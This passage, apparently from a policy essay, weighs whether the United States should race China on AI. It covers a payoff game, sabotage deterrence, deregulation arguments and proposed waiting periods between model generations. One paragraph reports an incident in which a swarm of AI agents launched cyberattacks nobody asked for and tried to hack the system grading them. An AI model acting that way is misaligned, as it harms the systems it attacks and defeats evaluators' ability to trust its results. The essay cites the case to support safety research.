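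Racing might still be the best choice for a country that expects its rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse this with a simple two-country game, and revise the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume.

| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Revised for the dangers of racing and the doubtful prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

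In the first row, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the second, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, so the authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still better if the rival races, so on these numbers alone, a cautious government would race.

Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a country that holds back makes its rival more likely to do the same. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back if one's own country does, and q the chance that it holds back if one's own country races. The average payoffs are:

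holding back = 3p

racing = 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

If racing is certain to make the rival race, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival would hold back in return is above one third. If there is a one-half chance that the rival would hold back even against a racing opponent, the chance that it would return restraint has to be above two thirds. If the rival's choice does not depend on one's own, holding back is never better. The paper warns against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and it leaves aside the possibility that a race ends in human extinction, which could make even losing to a rival the better outcome. The calculation still shows that the disagreement is mostly about how Beijing would respond to American restraint and Washington to Chinese restraint.

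### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the same fear of domination and predicts a stalemate. If a country seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by secret sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Each government would know this and hold back. The paper calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

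This idea is appealing because it requires little trust. Sabotaging a data centre costs a government far less than winning the AI race, and a government that believes it is about to lose its independence has a strong motive to try sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might gain some time but doubt they would work for long. Better methods and chips would gradually reduce the need for large data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. They note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime, and companies might defend themselves well enough to stop both cyberattacks and sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government that misread its rival's progress could start a war.

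The threat also works only if every government believes it. A leader that doubts its rivals would attack has no reason to slow down. Barnett and Scher add that rivals must be able to monitor each other's projects, which is easier while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. The stalemate is therefore most plausible now and for the next few years. It is not a permanent answer, but it is a reason to doubt any plan that assumes rivals will do nothing while the leader pulls away.

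### Giving up safeguards to stay ahead

Many politicians conclude from the race that safety rules should wait until it is won. President Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. The best argument for this view is that rules delay only the countries that obey them, and that a country that falls behind loses its say in how anyone uses the technology.

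In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this bargain the Regulation Sacrifice. Abiri argues that it makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause serious delay, and the security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of moving fast without safeguards.

He cites the speed at which Chinese models have caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. On a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes this to the rapid spread of methods and to falling costs. The price of running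 a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Percentages like these understate the lead, which CAISI later put at about eight months. But Abiri's argument requires only that the lead be short compared with the time a country would have to live without safeguards, and eight months is.

Abiri's argument is weakest against someone who expects AI to automate research, because then a few months might be all the leader needs. They would still have to show that safeguards would use up those months. A two-week test would leave most of an eight-month lead intact. And if AI is about to improve much faster, a mistake could do the most harm during the same months that the leader is ahead.

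Both countries have made this bargain in some form. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to require advance licences for all generative AI services, while keeping its rules on political content. On the American side, Anthropic warns that if Chinese models match American ones or are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release new models without adequate tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It concludes that the United States needs a longer lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrain, but the pressure it describes is real.

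### Spending part of the lead on safety

If the leader can slow down without losing its lead, it can choose to be cautious. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI development if necessary. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of one another on 30 November.

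Anthropic's proposal that day came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei opposes a halt because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. But he wants a law that would slow AI development. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases.

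The law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger new model to improve the next generation. The wait is meant to stop AI from building its successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei argued in September that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk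 of a disaster if they had an extra year or two to study such behaviour.

The waiting period would delay advanced AI by less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months with a 60-day wait and by 37 days with Anthropic's 14-day version. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent, and he stresses that the model's results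 are very uncertain.

The table subtracts Lifland's longer delay from leads of different lengths, on the assumption that Chinese companies do not slow down at all.

| American lead before the wait | After a delay of 3.5 months | After a delay of 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Half a month | China ahead by 1 month |
| 6 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| 9 months | 5.5 months | 4 months |

The United States would still be clearly ahead after the wait if its lead were nine months, but it might not be if the lead were four, and measurements made in 2026 support both figures. The table probably overstates how much of the lead would be lost, though, because a follower that learns partly by distilling American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly.

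According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as chip controls. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

Other critics say the wait is too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow to 85, when the driver should stop the car.

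Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. No American lead is close to that long, so the United States cannot secure enough time alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

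The figures support Lifland on this point even if Amodei is right about the risks. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than any recent measurement of the American lead. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead would just about cover it, but the United States would have to achieve that lead and then be willing to use it all up. Otherwise the time has to come from an agreement with China, which is the third step of Amodei's September plan.

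Governments have barely started on such an agreement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. China Books Review's *Before parity* advises Washington not to rush to exploit a lead that is probably temporary, but it also warns against cooperating too early, because China's record of cyber-espionage gives Americans little reason to trust it on AI safety.
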